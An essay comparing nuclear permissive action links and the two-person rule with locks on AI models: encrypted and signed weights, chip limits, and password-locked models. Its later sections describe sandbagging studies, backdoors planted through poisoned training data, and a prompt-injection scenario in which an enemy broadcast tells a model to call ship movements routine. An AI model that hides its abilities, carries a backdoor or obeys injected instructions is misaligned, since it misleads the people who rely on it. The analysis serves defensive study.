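By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. American law required that the weapons stay under American control, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sent a team to check. In Germany and Turkey the inspectors found aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs loaded and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take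 off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that a PAL should guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies, and that allies were the original motivation. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

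Not all officials saw an emergency. The *NSAM List* of Kennedy's directives includes one from April 1961 on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. But *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memo sent to Kennedy during the Berlin crisis later that year, reported a military task force's view that the safeguards against accidental detonation were adequate.

Engineers at Sandia and Los Alamos were already working on a lock, and Sandia showed Congress a prototype in the spring of 1961. A year later Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what it would take to fit locks to the weapons in Europe. Wiesner's reply, which forms part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), set out four aims in order of technical difficulty:

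1. Stop a single "psychotic" individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make the weapons useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized them by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures partly met the first aim. He wrote that only a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock could fully meet the fourth. He still recommended equipment that was ready for a crash programme, and priced five versions of it.

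| Weapons to be locked | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The same, plus American forces' NATO weapons outside Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
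| The same, plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the last and widest option in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160) and ordered urgent research into more advanced locks. Project PAL received the government's highest priority the following March (United States National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

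By the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, some weapons had PALs, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which even the cheapest of Wiesner's options covered, did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if necessary to prevent a launch without the President's explicit permission.

### From combination locks to coded switches

The first devices were mechanical combination locks. Some covered the socket for an arming plug, and others blocked a circuit or the cavity where a component had to go. Wiesner recommended these locks as a stopgap for bombs that were hard to modify. He recommended an internal electromechanical switch that needed a preset number for other bombs and for longer-range missiles. He made no specific recommendation for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to use near the front line.

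Later designs had longer codes and more functions. The government keeps most details secret, and published accounts disagree on some of them, but this general trend is clear.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later more | Later versions let two people each hold part of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable unit |
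| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; a crew can enter the code from the cockpit of some aircraft |
| Category C | 6 digits | Allows only a limited number of wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, including ones for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

A thief who could try ten codes a second without limit would open a four-digit lock within 17 minutes and a six-digit lock within about 28 hours. A 12-digit lock could take more than 3,000 years. Limiting the number of tries protects even a short code. With *k* different guesses at a code of *d* digits, the chance of success is *k*/10^*d*, so ten guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

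Limiting the number of tries makes the weapon easier to disable. Suppose a tired crew mistypes a code once in 50 attempts and the lock allows three tries. If the mistakes are independent, the crew will lock itself out only once in 125,000 cases. But if headquarters has sent the wrong code, every try will fail, however carefully the crew types. And an intruder who only wants to disable the weapon can do so by entering wrong codes.

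### Why the lock is deep inside the weapon

A thief can also wire around the lock without the code. Early PALs were vulnerable to this because engineers added them to the weapon's existing circuits.

An American design memo from 1961 describes the basic remedy. A small decoder sits in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, and a cable runs from it to a connector near the surface, where the crew enters the code. Until the decoder receives the code, an open switch interrupts the arming circuits. Cutting the cable or tearing off the connector leaves the switch open. To bypass it, a thief would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together correctly. Sandia and Los Alamos also disguised the switch so that someone without the manual could not easily tell what it did.

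Engineers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, took a different approach in 1961. They did not think they could build an indestructible lock, so they tried to make the weapon ruin itself if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In later weapons, a protective skin surrounds the PAL or the whole warhead, and breaking through it permanently disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory.

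In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported that experts believed this would defeat even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. A weapons designer whom Bellovin quotes compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Outsiders cannot check such claims. A thief would still have the plutonium or uranium, which a capable state might use in its own weapon.

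Tamper protection brings back the danger of failing impotent. The protective skin can detect X-rays, for example, because a thief might use them to study the lock. But nuclear explosions also produce intense X-rays, and an enemy might set one off to disable incoming warheads. The designers therefore had to keep X-rays from such an explosion from triggering the anti-theft system and disabling the warhead.

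### The military's objection

American commanders resisted PALs for a long time on "always" grounds. They did not want to lose their independence, and they feared that a faulty lock would leave them with useless weapons in a crisis.

One objection was the Army's old complaint about sensing switches, that an extra part would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner told Kennedy that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability.

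The other part was harder to answer, because even if the lock works perfectly, a crew without the code can't fire the weapon. Wiesner called this "a communication and management problem". In the simplest arrangement, he wrote, a headquarters that could send an order to fire could also send the code. If both travel in one message, the lock adds very little risk of failure. If the code travels in a separate message that gets through 80% of the time, one in five crews that receive a valid order will be unable to obey it.

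The lock matters most when no order arrives. Officers with predelegated authority may be entitled to fire after an attack has cut them off from their leaders, but they can't if the code was in a headquarters that has been destroyed. Wiesner proposed letting the government release the combination to the American custodian in the field when circumstances demanded it. This would make the weapons as ready to use, and as weakly controlled, as they were before they had locks.

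Commanders eventually accepted PALs partly because the locks also helped on the "always" side. In a crisis, the army could scatter locked weapons across Europe, making it harder for an enemy to destroy or capture them all at once. Without locks, each new site would have been another place where someone might misuse a weapon.

### Who holds the codes

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wrote that the designers needed to know which level of command would hold the code. Wiesner had left this open because his locks would work with the code at any level. He also asked whether different weapons should have different combinations. If all weapons share one combination, a single short message can unlock the whole force, but a single leak can also compromise all of it. Category D locks allow a middle option because each weapon can accept several codes, so one transmission can unlock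 a chosen group.

Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official for atomic energy, described the main difficulty in 1987. If too many places hold the codes, control suffers, but if too few hold them, an enemy attack may destroy them all. Suppose *n* headquarters each hold a full set. Each survives an attack with probability *s* and leaks the codes in a given year with probability *l*. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one set survives is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, and the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − *l*)^*n*. With *s* = 0.5 and *l* = 0.001, the results are:

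| Headquarters holding the codes | Chance that a set survives an attack | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% |

Every row assumes the same lock. The first few extra headquarters provide most of the benefit, but each additional one adds almost as much risk of a leak as the one before. A government can reduce that risk by changing the codes regularly, so that a stolen list soon becomes useless, but then it must get every new code to the right weapon. In the 1990s the United States began developing a computerised system to do this, which became fully operational in 2001. The National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes for the Minuteman III, the current US land-based missile, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

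People also lose codes. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, later claimed that Clinton's codes had been missing for months and that the United States could not have retaliated without them. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a specialist blog, found a similar story in a book by one of Clinton's military aides, but gave reasons to doubt the book's reliability. The missing codes were for authentication, so the President could have been unable to prove his identity even if every PAL worked.

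### The dispute over the zeros

NSAM 160 covered NATO weapons, so it did not apply to Minuteman missiles, which were based in silos in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on PALs for these missiles until officials had considered a feasibility study. There was also a case for locks on weapons in the United States. General Horace Wade, who served under the bomber commander Thomas Power, later said he had worried that Power was not stable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force.

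Robert McNamara believed that, as defense secretary, he had personally made sure the missiles had locks. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, describes telling McNamara that the locks were there but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set them all to 00000000. The launch checklist instructed crews to confirm that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. Blair thought the command worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might impede a wartime order. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

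In a reply to the House Armed Services Committee, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual from June 1973 states that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. Its launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch, but none for entering a code first. A manual from March 1978 adds a step for entering the code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 attributes the change to a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre and sending it with the launch order.

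These documents support Blair on the main point. The phrase "under normal conditions" leaves room to argue about what crews would have dialled in a war, but the checklist contains nothing else to dial. The official history also makes the exact digits less important, because if the enable code was already in the launch centre, the lock could not have stopped the crew. In the earlier model, the lock blocked none of the crew's legitimate launches (*a* = 0) and passed all of their illegitimate ones (*b* = 1). Other safeguards remained, including the need for more than one person to turn the launch keys.

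Blair's two accounts give different impressions of why the Air Force changed the system. In 2004 he stressed his own campaign, including a 1977 article on the danger that terrorists might seize a launch centre. In 2015 he stressed money. The command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. It then needed a technical barrier because only one person would be awake. The official history supports the second explanation.

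Tight control tends to produce workarounds like the preset code, a tendency known as the "paradox of control", as Feaver told the Senate. Reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that even presidents and defense secretaries had often "floundered in the dark".

### Forces that relied on people

For decades, the US Navy did not put PALs on its submarine missiles. A submarine at sea is very hard to capture, and no foreign troops have custody of its weapons. Radio messages may also reach it slowly or not at all. A lock would have offered less protection there than on a German runway, and the risk that the crew would lack the code would have been greater. The Navy relied on a procedure that used several keys and involved most of the crew. When it added a coded control in the 1990s, it put the launch keys in safes that nobody on board could open until the combination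 arrived with the launch order.

In 1995, a member of the House of Lords asked whether British Trident missiles would carry PALs, and the government declined to comment in detail (Hansard, 1995). Rear Admiral John Gower, a former submarine commander who later oversaw nuclear policy at the defence ministry, states in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the British Trident system has no PALs.

Gower attributes this to Britain's policy of "last resort". A large enough attack could kill the prime minister and the deputies and destroy the means of sending an order. Each prime minister therefore writes a sealed letter that is kept aboard the submarine, and the commanding officer may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that such an attack has happened. If the letter orders retaliation, the crew must be able to carry it out without hearing from anyone. A PAL would defeat this policy if its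 code were kept in London, and it would not stop the crew from launching without authorization if the code were kept on board.

The defence ministry gave a different reason in 2007. It told the BBC that safeguards like PALs were "not relevant" because a launch needs a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). This is a good argument against the risk of a lone officer acting in secret, but it is weaker against a captain who persuades the crew that a false order is genuine, since the crew would then cooperate.

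Releasing Britain's earlier bombs also depended on a chain of people. Gower writes that the prime minister, nominated ministers or, in an extreme emergency, the air force commander had initial authority to release them. Once the prime minister had assigned weapons to NATO, some decisions about their tactical use could pass to NATO's commanders. Gower does not describe the locks on these bombs, so this account is better evidence about authority than about hardware.

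### What the locks achieved

No American nuclear weapon has ever been detonated without authority, but PALs cannot be the only reason, because the same is true of submarine missiles that had no PALs. Cases where the holder of a weapon lacked the means to use it are better evidence for PALs. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. It could not operate the weapons because Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up.

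In Europe, PALs allowed Kennedy to keep American weapons with allied forces without relying on armed sentries to prevent unauthorized use. The estimated price of $23.4 million, roughly $245 million in today's money, was small for a nuclear programme. But in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, probably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Fitting the rest took another two years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

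The protection also weakens once a war begins. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorised use before the President has authorised any nuclear strike. After a first limited strike, forces need more freedom to adapt, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows just when leaders most want to control escalation.

Minuteman shows another drawback of locks, which Wiesner's estimates did not include. McNamara believed that the locks worked, so he had no reason to order a new code or post more guards. He could have done either if he had known that the crews already had the code.

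## What a lock on a model can and cannot do

A thief can copy a model's weights without taking a lock such as a login screen, whereas a permissive action link (PAL) is built into a nuclear bomb and stays with it if the bomb is stolen.

Engineers have built or proposed several kinds of lock that might do better:

| Lock | Who holds the key | What it stops | How it can fail when staff need the model |
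|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Whoever runs the key server | A thief who copies the file | The server is out of reach |
| Signed weights and attestation | Whoever signs new versions | Someone who swaps in another model | An urgent repair has no signature yet |
| Permissions on tools and data | The headquarters' administrators | Actions outside the model's job | The model can't read data that a new crisis makes relevant |
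| Limits built into chips | The manufacturer or a licensing government | Use by unapproved owners | The licence expires or someone revokes it |
| Password inside the model | Anyone who knows the password | Users without the password | Staff enter the wrong password and get weak answers |

### Encrypted weights

Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can use them without a digital key. The headquarters stores only the scrambled file. When its computer starts, the processor records what software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, a step called attestation. A key server elsewhere checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved machines and software. If everything matches, the server sends the key, and the computer unscrambles the weights inside a protected area that even its operators can't read.

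Protection of this kind, known as confidential computing, slows models only slightly in normal use. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured systems by 1% to 3%, though standard software settings could increase the slowdown to between 30% and 40%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

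Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and start-up take, which would matter most to staff restarting a computer during an attack. They work for a company in this field, and they assumed, without testing, that the protection would resist an attacker.

Published accounts also disagree on whether the weights stay encrypted in the memory of the graphics processors, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the same Nvidia products leave the weights unencrypted there and only control which software may read them, because encrypting that memory would make the model far too slow. If *CloakLM* is right, an enemy who captured the machine and had a good laboratory might be able to read the weights directly.

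In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts helped rank the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth. The module would be the closest equivalent to a late PAL with its protective skin, but it is still a proposal.

### Signed weights and attestation

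A developer can run a model's weight file through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Attestation then lets a distant headquarters confirm that the approved version is running.

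Banerjee and Aarne recommend signatures against an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. They want computers to check the signature again while the model is in service, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. The check is much harder during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with.

An attacker could also leave the weights alone and replace the model's standing instructions with ones that contain the trigger for a backdoor. A headquarters can guard against this by having the instructions signed as well, but it can't do the same for intelligence reports that haven't been written yet.

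Because the check is exact, it can also fail impotent. One damaged bit among trillions would probably make no difference to the model's advice, but the fingerprint would no longer match and the model would not load. A spare copy of the file solves that problem. It doesn't help if the developer fixes a serious fault in the middle of a war, because the headquarters can't load the new version until the right people have signed it.

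### Permissions on tools and data

Some models can search databases, send messages or run programs. Ordinary software outside the model controls which of its requests are carried out. A headquarters might let its model read patrol reports but not send anything to a ship. The software blocks forbidden requests whatever their cause, including a backdoor. Permissions can therefore limit the damage from a sabotaged model, but they don't improve its advice.

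The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked better permission systems third in importance. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND, the research organisation that managed the review, asked independent reviewers to look for bias from such interests.

A model's permissions reflect what planners expected. Suppose the model may read reports only from the northern region, and the attack comes in the south. An administrator could widen its access in a minute, but staff may not be able to reach one. After this happens once, they will probably ask for the model to have access to everything in advance, much as Strategic Air Command set the codes on its locks to zeros.

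### Limits built into chips

A government could also require locks in the processors. A chip might need a new licence every few months, for example, or run only models with an approved signature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a proposal for purpose-built hardware called FlexHEG and notes that existing secure processors already do some of what it would do. The paper considers these processors workable for smaller models, but not for the largest until the protected area reliably covers the graphics processors too. That may be changing, since Asad and Grunseid's tests included a model with 397 billion weights on eight graphics processors. However, all eight were in one machine, and the largest models may need several machines.

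Chip limits are better suited to keeping models away from other countries than to controlling a state's own headquarters. If all its computers depend on one licensing authority, a single mistaken or forged cancellation could stop them all, a common-cause failure.

A buyer must also trust whoever controls the licences. When American officials considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that it might contain a kill switch the United States could operate. An army that runs its models on foreign chips with built-in limits would have the same worry.

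### A password inside the model

The last kind of lock is part of the model's behaviour. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models on two sets of examples. Prompts that contained a password came with answers from a strong model, and similar prompts without it came with answers from a much weaker one. If *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer, the training data were

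{(*x*, *y*) : *y* from the weak model} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, *y*) : *y* from the strong model}.

The trained model still has the strong model's ability but shows it only when the password is in the prompt.

A developer would build a password lock in much the same way as a backdoor. The password is a trigger, although it releases a useful ability rather than a harmful behaviour. An armed force that orders a password-locked model is asking its supplier to plant a hidden conditional behaviour, and has to trust that the model contains no others. A backdoor scanner might well flag the password, and investigators would then have to work out whether they had found the approved lock or an attacker's trigger.

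The lock can also fail without anyone noticing. A bomber crew with the wrong code finds out because the weapon stays locked. A model trained in this way still answers without the password, but it answers like a weaker model, so an officer who mistypes the password may mistake a poor assessment for the best the model can produce.

Greenblatt and colleagues built their locks to study how testers might uncover hidden abilities, and found that anyone who could train the model further could easily open them. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training that opened one lock could also open others, including some with different passwords. When good examples were not available, rewarding the model for better answers often worked too. The models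 were small, mostly with about 7 billion weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a model ten times that size. One team prepared five versions of the model. Two had password locks, and three were harmless but had distracting habits such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five correctly and mistook all three harmless versions for locked ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

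Opening the locks was much easier than finding them. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved the harmless versions too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been locked. An armed force that suspects its supplier of hiding an ability could therefore try to train the lock away without first proving that it exists.

That remedy worked only when the correct answer came from the task where the model was underperforming; training on tasks it already did well had no effect. The tests also used questions with clear answers, but nobody can supply the correct answer when the question is what a neighbour's fleet intends to do. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance a model develops by itself may be harder to undo than a password lock.

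Someone who holds the weights can also interfere with the model's calculations directly. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, gave four models prompts that encouraged wrong answers. They looked at attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and identified those that became less connected to the heads they are usually linked with. Switching off a small share of these heads recovered some of the lost accuracy in all four models. When the prompts did not encourage wrong answers, switching off the same heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about passwords because the behaviour came from a prompt rather than from training.

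Users who can reach a model only through its provider's interface can't do any of this. But *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) argues that they can still share passwords and get round some of the locks with cleverly worded prompts. In the paper's design, separate software checks who the user is and attaches small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse whatever that user isn't allowed to do. In tests, the model refused all the locked requests, and attacks succeeded no more than 5% of the time. The model's other abilities fell by up to 7%.

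He and colleagues also found a failure on the "always" side. When they used existing methods to attach several sets of extra weights, the refusals reinforced one another until the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". They solved this by capping the strength of the combined weights.

### Removing an ability instead

A developer can try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. It had picked up the skill from security material in its general training data and from security tasks in a later training stage that rewarded success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

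The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

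Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. A model that is good at programming can apparently work out much of the rest.

Removing a skill from a model leaves no password for a thief to steal, but it also means the owner has no password to restore the skill. A headquarters that wanted help defending its own network would find the model somewhat weaker. Someone else with the weights could try to train the skill back in, and Moonshot can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

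### A correct code and an unsound model

A lock like a PAL, which keeps unauthorized people from using a working weapon, does not protect against a backdoored model, which fails even when an authorized user has entered every code correctly.

Suppose the coastal state whose model played down any threat from the port of Maren runs it on approved hardware at its headquarters. The key server has checked the machine and sent the key, the signature on the weights is valid, and the officer on duty has permission to read the reports and has typed the right password. All the locks have worked, but the model still describes the landing ships as part of an exercise.

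A signature proves that the weights have not changed since someone signed them, not that they were sound at the time. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith, and the same backdoor will pass the signature check at every headquarters. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of poisoning and an independent 1% chance that someone swaps the weights later. The total risk is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99, or about 1.1%. A perfect signature check reduces it to 0.1%, and no further check for changes will reduce it more.

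Locks can make a backdoor harder to find. The best detection methods need the weights or the activations, and encryption that hides the weights from a thief may also hide them from the customer's inspectors. Asad and Grunseid note that Nvidia's protected mode deliberately disables some of the tools that record what the processor is doing. An armed force that wants sealed weights should have its inspectors examine the model before anyone seals it.

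### Orders and enemy text in one stream

Launch crews can reject a forged order, however urgent or convincing it sounds, because they check its authenticating code.

A language model has no such separate check. Its whole prompt, including any text written by the enemy, arrives as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to. It will usually ignore an instruction inside a document, but it may not always.

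Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection, placing instructions in text that a model will read. Suppose an enemy knows that a headquarters uses a model to summarise intercepted radio messages. The enemy could broadcast a message that ends with an instruction to describe all ship movements as routine. This requires no password, network access or backdoor in the model. If the model does have a backdoor, the same message can deliver the trigger.

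Developers train models to give more weight to some sources of instructions than to others, and use filters to screen incoming documents. These defences stop many attacks, but none is known to stop them all. Even a low success rate may be too high, because an enemy can keep trying. If each message has an independent 1 in 200 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 messages works is about 63%. A PAL can limit the number of attempts by locking after a few wrong codes. A headquarters can't set the same limit, because it has to keep reading enemy messages even after a few look suspicious.

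Putting a secret code in the prompt would not solve the problem. The headquarters could tell the model to obey only text that carries the code, but the model would check for it by predicting tokens, as it does everything else. So it might obey a message without the code or repeat the code in an answer. Ordinary software can check a digital signature exactly, which is a good defence against forged orders. But the signature only shows who sent a message. A genuine, signed report from a patrol ship may still quote an enemy broadcast word for word.

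Keeping the two kinds of text apart works better. One model, with no access to tools, reads the enemy's messages and fills in a form with each ship's type, position and time of sighting. Ordinary software checks the form, and a second model receives only the form. The form has no field for an injected sentence. The enemy may still trick the first model into entering a false position, and the form omits anything its designers did not think to include, such as signs of panic in a captain's message.

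### When the key server is out of reach

Suppose a regional headquarters keeps its model encrypted and gets the key from a server in the capital. The computer holds the key only in working memory, so the model keeps running if the link fails, but it needs the server to restart after a power cut. Missiles then cut both the power and the link. A generator soon brings the computer back, but it can't reach the server, so the model stays locked with forty new reports waiting.

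If the model stays locked, the staff must read the reports themselves. Like other shutdown rules, the lock gives the enemy a target, in this case the server and its cables.

The system could instead unlock by default whenever it can't reach the server. The staff could then use the model again at once, but so could anyone who stole the computer and unplugged its network cable. The machine must already contain a usable key for this to work, much as the Minuteman launch centres contained the enable code.

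A third option is to keep a key at the headquarters, on a sealed device in a safe. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to tie licensed weights to a single machine. If the headquarters did both, a thief would need that machine as well as the key.

To compare the three rules, suppose that in a war each headquarters has a 30% chance of having to restart without the link and a 2% chance of losing its computer to the enemy. The local key is lost or broken 5% of the time when the staff need it, and an enemy who captures the computer also gets the key 25% of the time.

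| Rule | Staff lose the model | Enemy gets a working model |
|---|---|---|
| Stay locked | 30% | 0% |
| Unlock by default | 0% | 2% |
| Locally held key | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The zero in the first row depends on the assumption that the hardware protects the weights even in enemy hands. Asad and Grunseid disagree with *CloakLM* on this point.

The risk in the last column is more serious than it looks because the enemy could privately test thousands of messages on a captured model, find the ones that mislead it, and broadcast them to the other headquarters. If ten headquarters face independent risks, the enemy has about an 18% chance of getting at least one working copy with default unlocking and 5% with local keys.

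Local keys also make it harder to withdraw a faulty model. If the developer discovers a backdoor, it can set the key server to stop unlocking that version, but a headquarters with its own key and no outside connection would keep using it, perhaps for weeks. Making the key expire after seven days would limit this danger, but it would also lock the staff out if a siege cut them off for longer than that.

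Staff with a good manual procedure could manage with a key that expires quickly, or with no key at all. A crew that relies on a model to sort missile warnings in minutes would need a key that stays valid for longer than any likely break in communications.

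## The two-person rule, with people and with models

A lock opens for anyone who has the right code, so a government also has to guard against the people who hold the codes. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act. The US Air Force applies it to maintenance as well as to launches. Wellerstein (2018) reports in *Two-man rule* that the Air Force's stated aim is to keep a lone person from making a mistake or carrying out an unauthorised procedure on a weapon or critical component.

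Air Force policy requires each person on a two-person team to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so someone who can't tell a routine repair from sabotage doesn't qualify.

### How a Minuteman crew launches

Two officers share each shift in an underground launch centre. When a coded launch order arrives, they compare a code in it with one in a sealed authenticator, a packet that they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one. If the codes match, both officers must agree that the order is valid before they go on.

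The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the next steps at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that is now a museum. Each officer took a launch key from the safe, put it into a console and strapped into a chair. The commander read out the codes, the deputy repeated them, and they turned their keys in unison. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. In the more recent procedure that F.E. Warren Air Force Base describes, a key and three other switches have to turn at the same moment, which is too many for one person.

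All this produces only one "vote" to launch, and the missiles need two from separate crews. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, explains that five crews serve each squadron of 50 missiles and that any two of them can launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. An airborne command post can also supply a vote.

Requiring both officers in a crew to act favours "never", because one unwilling officer can stop that crew. Accepting any two votes from the five crews favours "always", because the other crews can override one that tries to block a valid order. If each crew has an independent 10% chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling, a launch that needs two votes would fail in about 1 case in 2,000, while one that needs all five would fail 41% of the time.

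### Screening the people

The rule works better if both people are trustworthy. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out how commanders choose and watch the people who work with nuclear weapons. The programme also covers those who control the sealed authenticators, according to the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014).

A certifying official first reviews a candidate's security investigation and medical and personal records. The evaluation continues for as long as the person holds the job. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and doctors must tell the official about treatment, medication or stress that could impair a member's work. The official can suspend a member at once, without starting the formal process of removing their certification. Commanders must keep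 the number of these jobs to a minimum.

F.E. Warren Air Force Base notes that this screening helps on both sides of the always/never problem. It is meant to remove people who might try to launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered to.

Screening can miss insider threats, and a duty to report colleagues depends on people's incentives to carry it out. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. They also describe Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the Army was short of people with his training.

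### The rule stops below the President

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran training as a Minuteman crewman, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. At a board of inquiry it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful, and in 1975 it discharged him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". A senior general later claimed that Hering had put conditions on his willingness to turn the key. Hering denied it and said he had always been committed to following orders.

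His question exposed a gap in the procedure. Two officers use the authenticator to confirm that an order is genuine, but neither the second officer nor the second crew learns anything about why the President gave it. According to Knight-Boyle, only senior officers at the command centre that receives the order, and probably the head of Strategic Command, have enough information to question it. General Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told her that these officers would ask questions and must refuse an illegal order. Greg Weaver, another former official she interviewed, was more worried about a president who behaved erratically during a war, when there would be a legal argument for many more strikes, than about one who suddenly "went crazy".

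Several proposals would require someone else to agree:

| Proposal | Who must agree | When |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Stone, 1975 | Most of a committee of congressional leaders | First use |
| Markey and Lieu, 2017, reintroduced in 2025 | Congress | First use |
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | The defense secretary, that the order is valid, and the attorney general, that it is legal | Except under enemy attack |
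| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018 | The next two people in the line of succession | Unless nobody can reach them in time |

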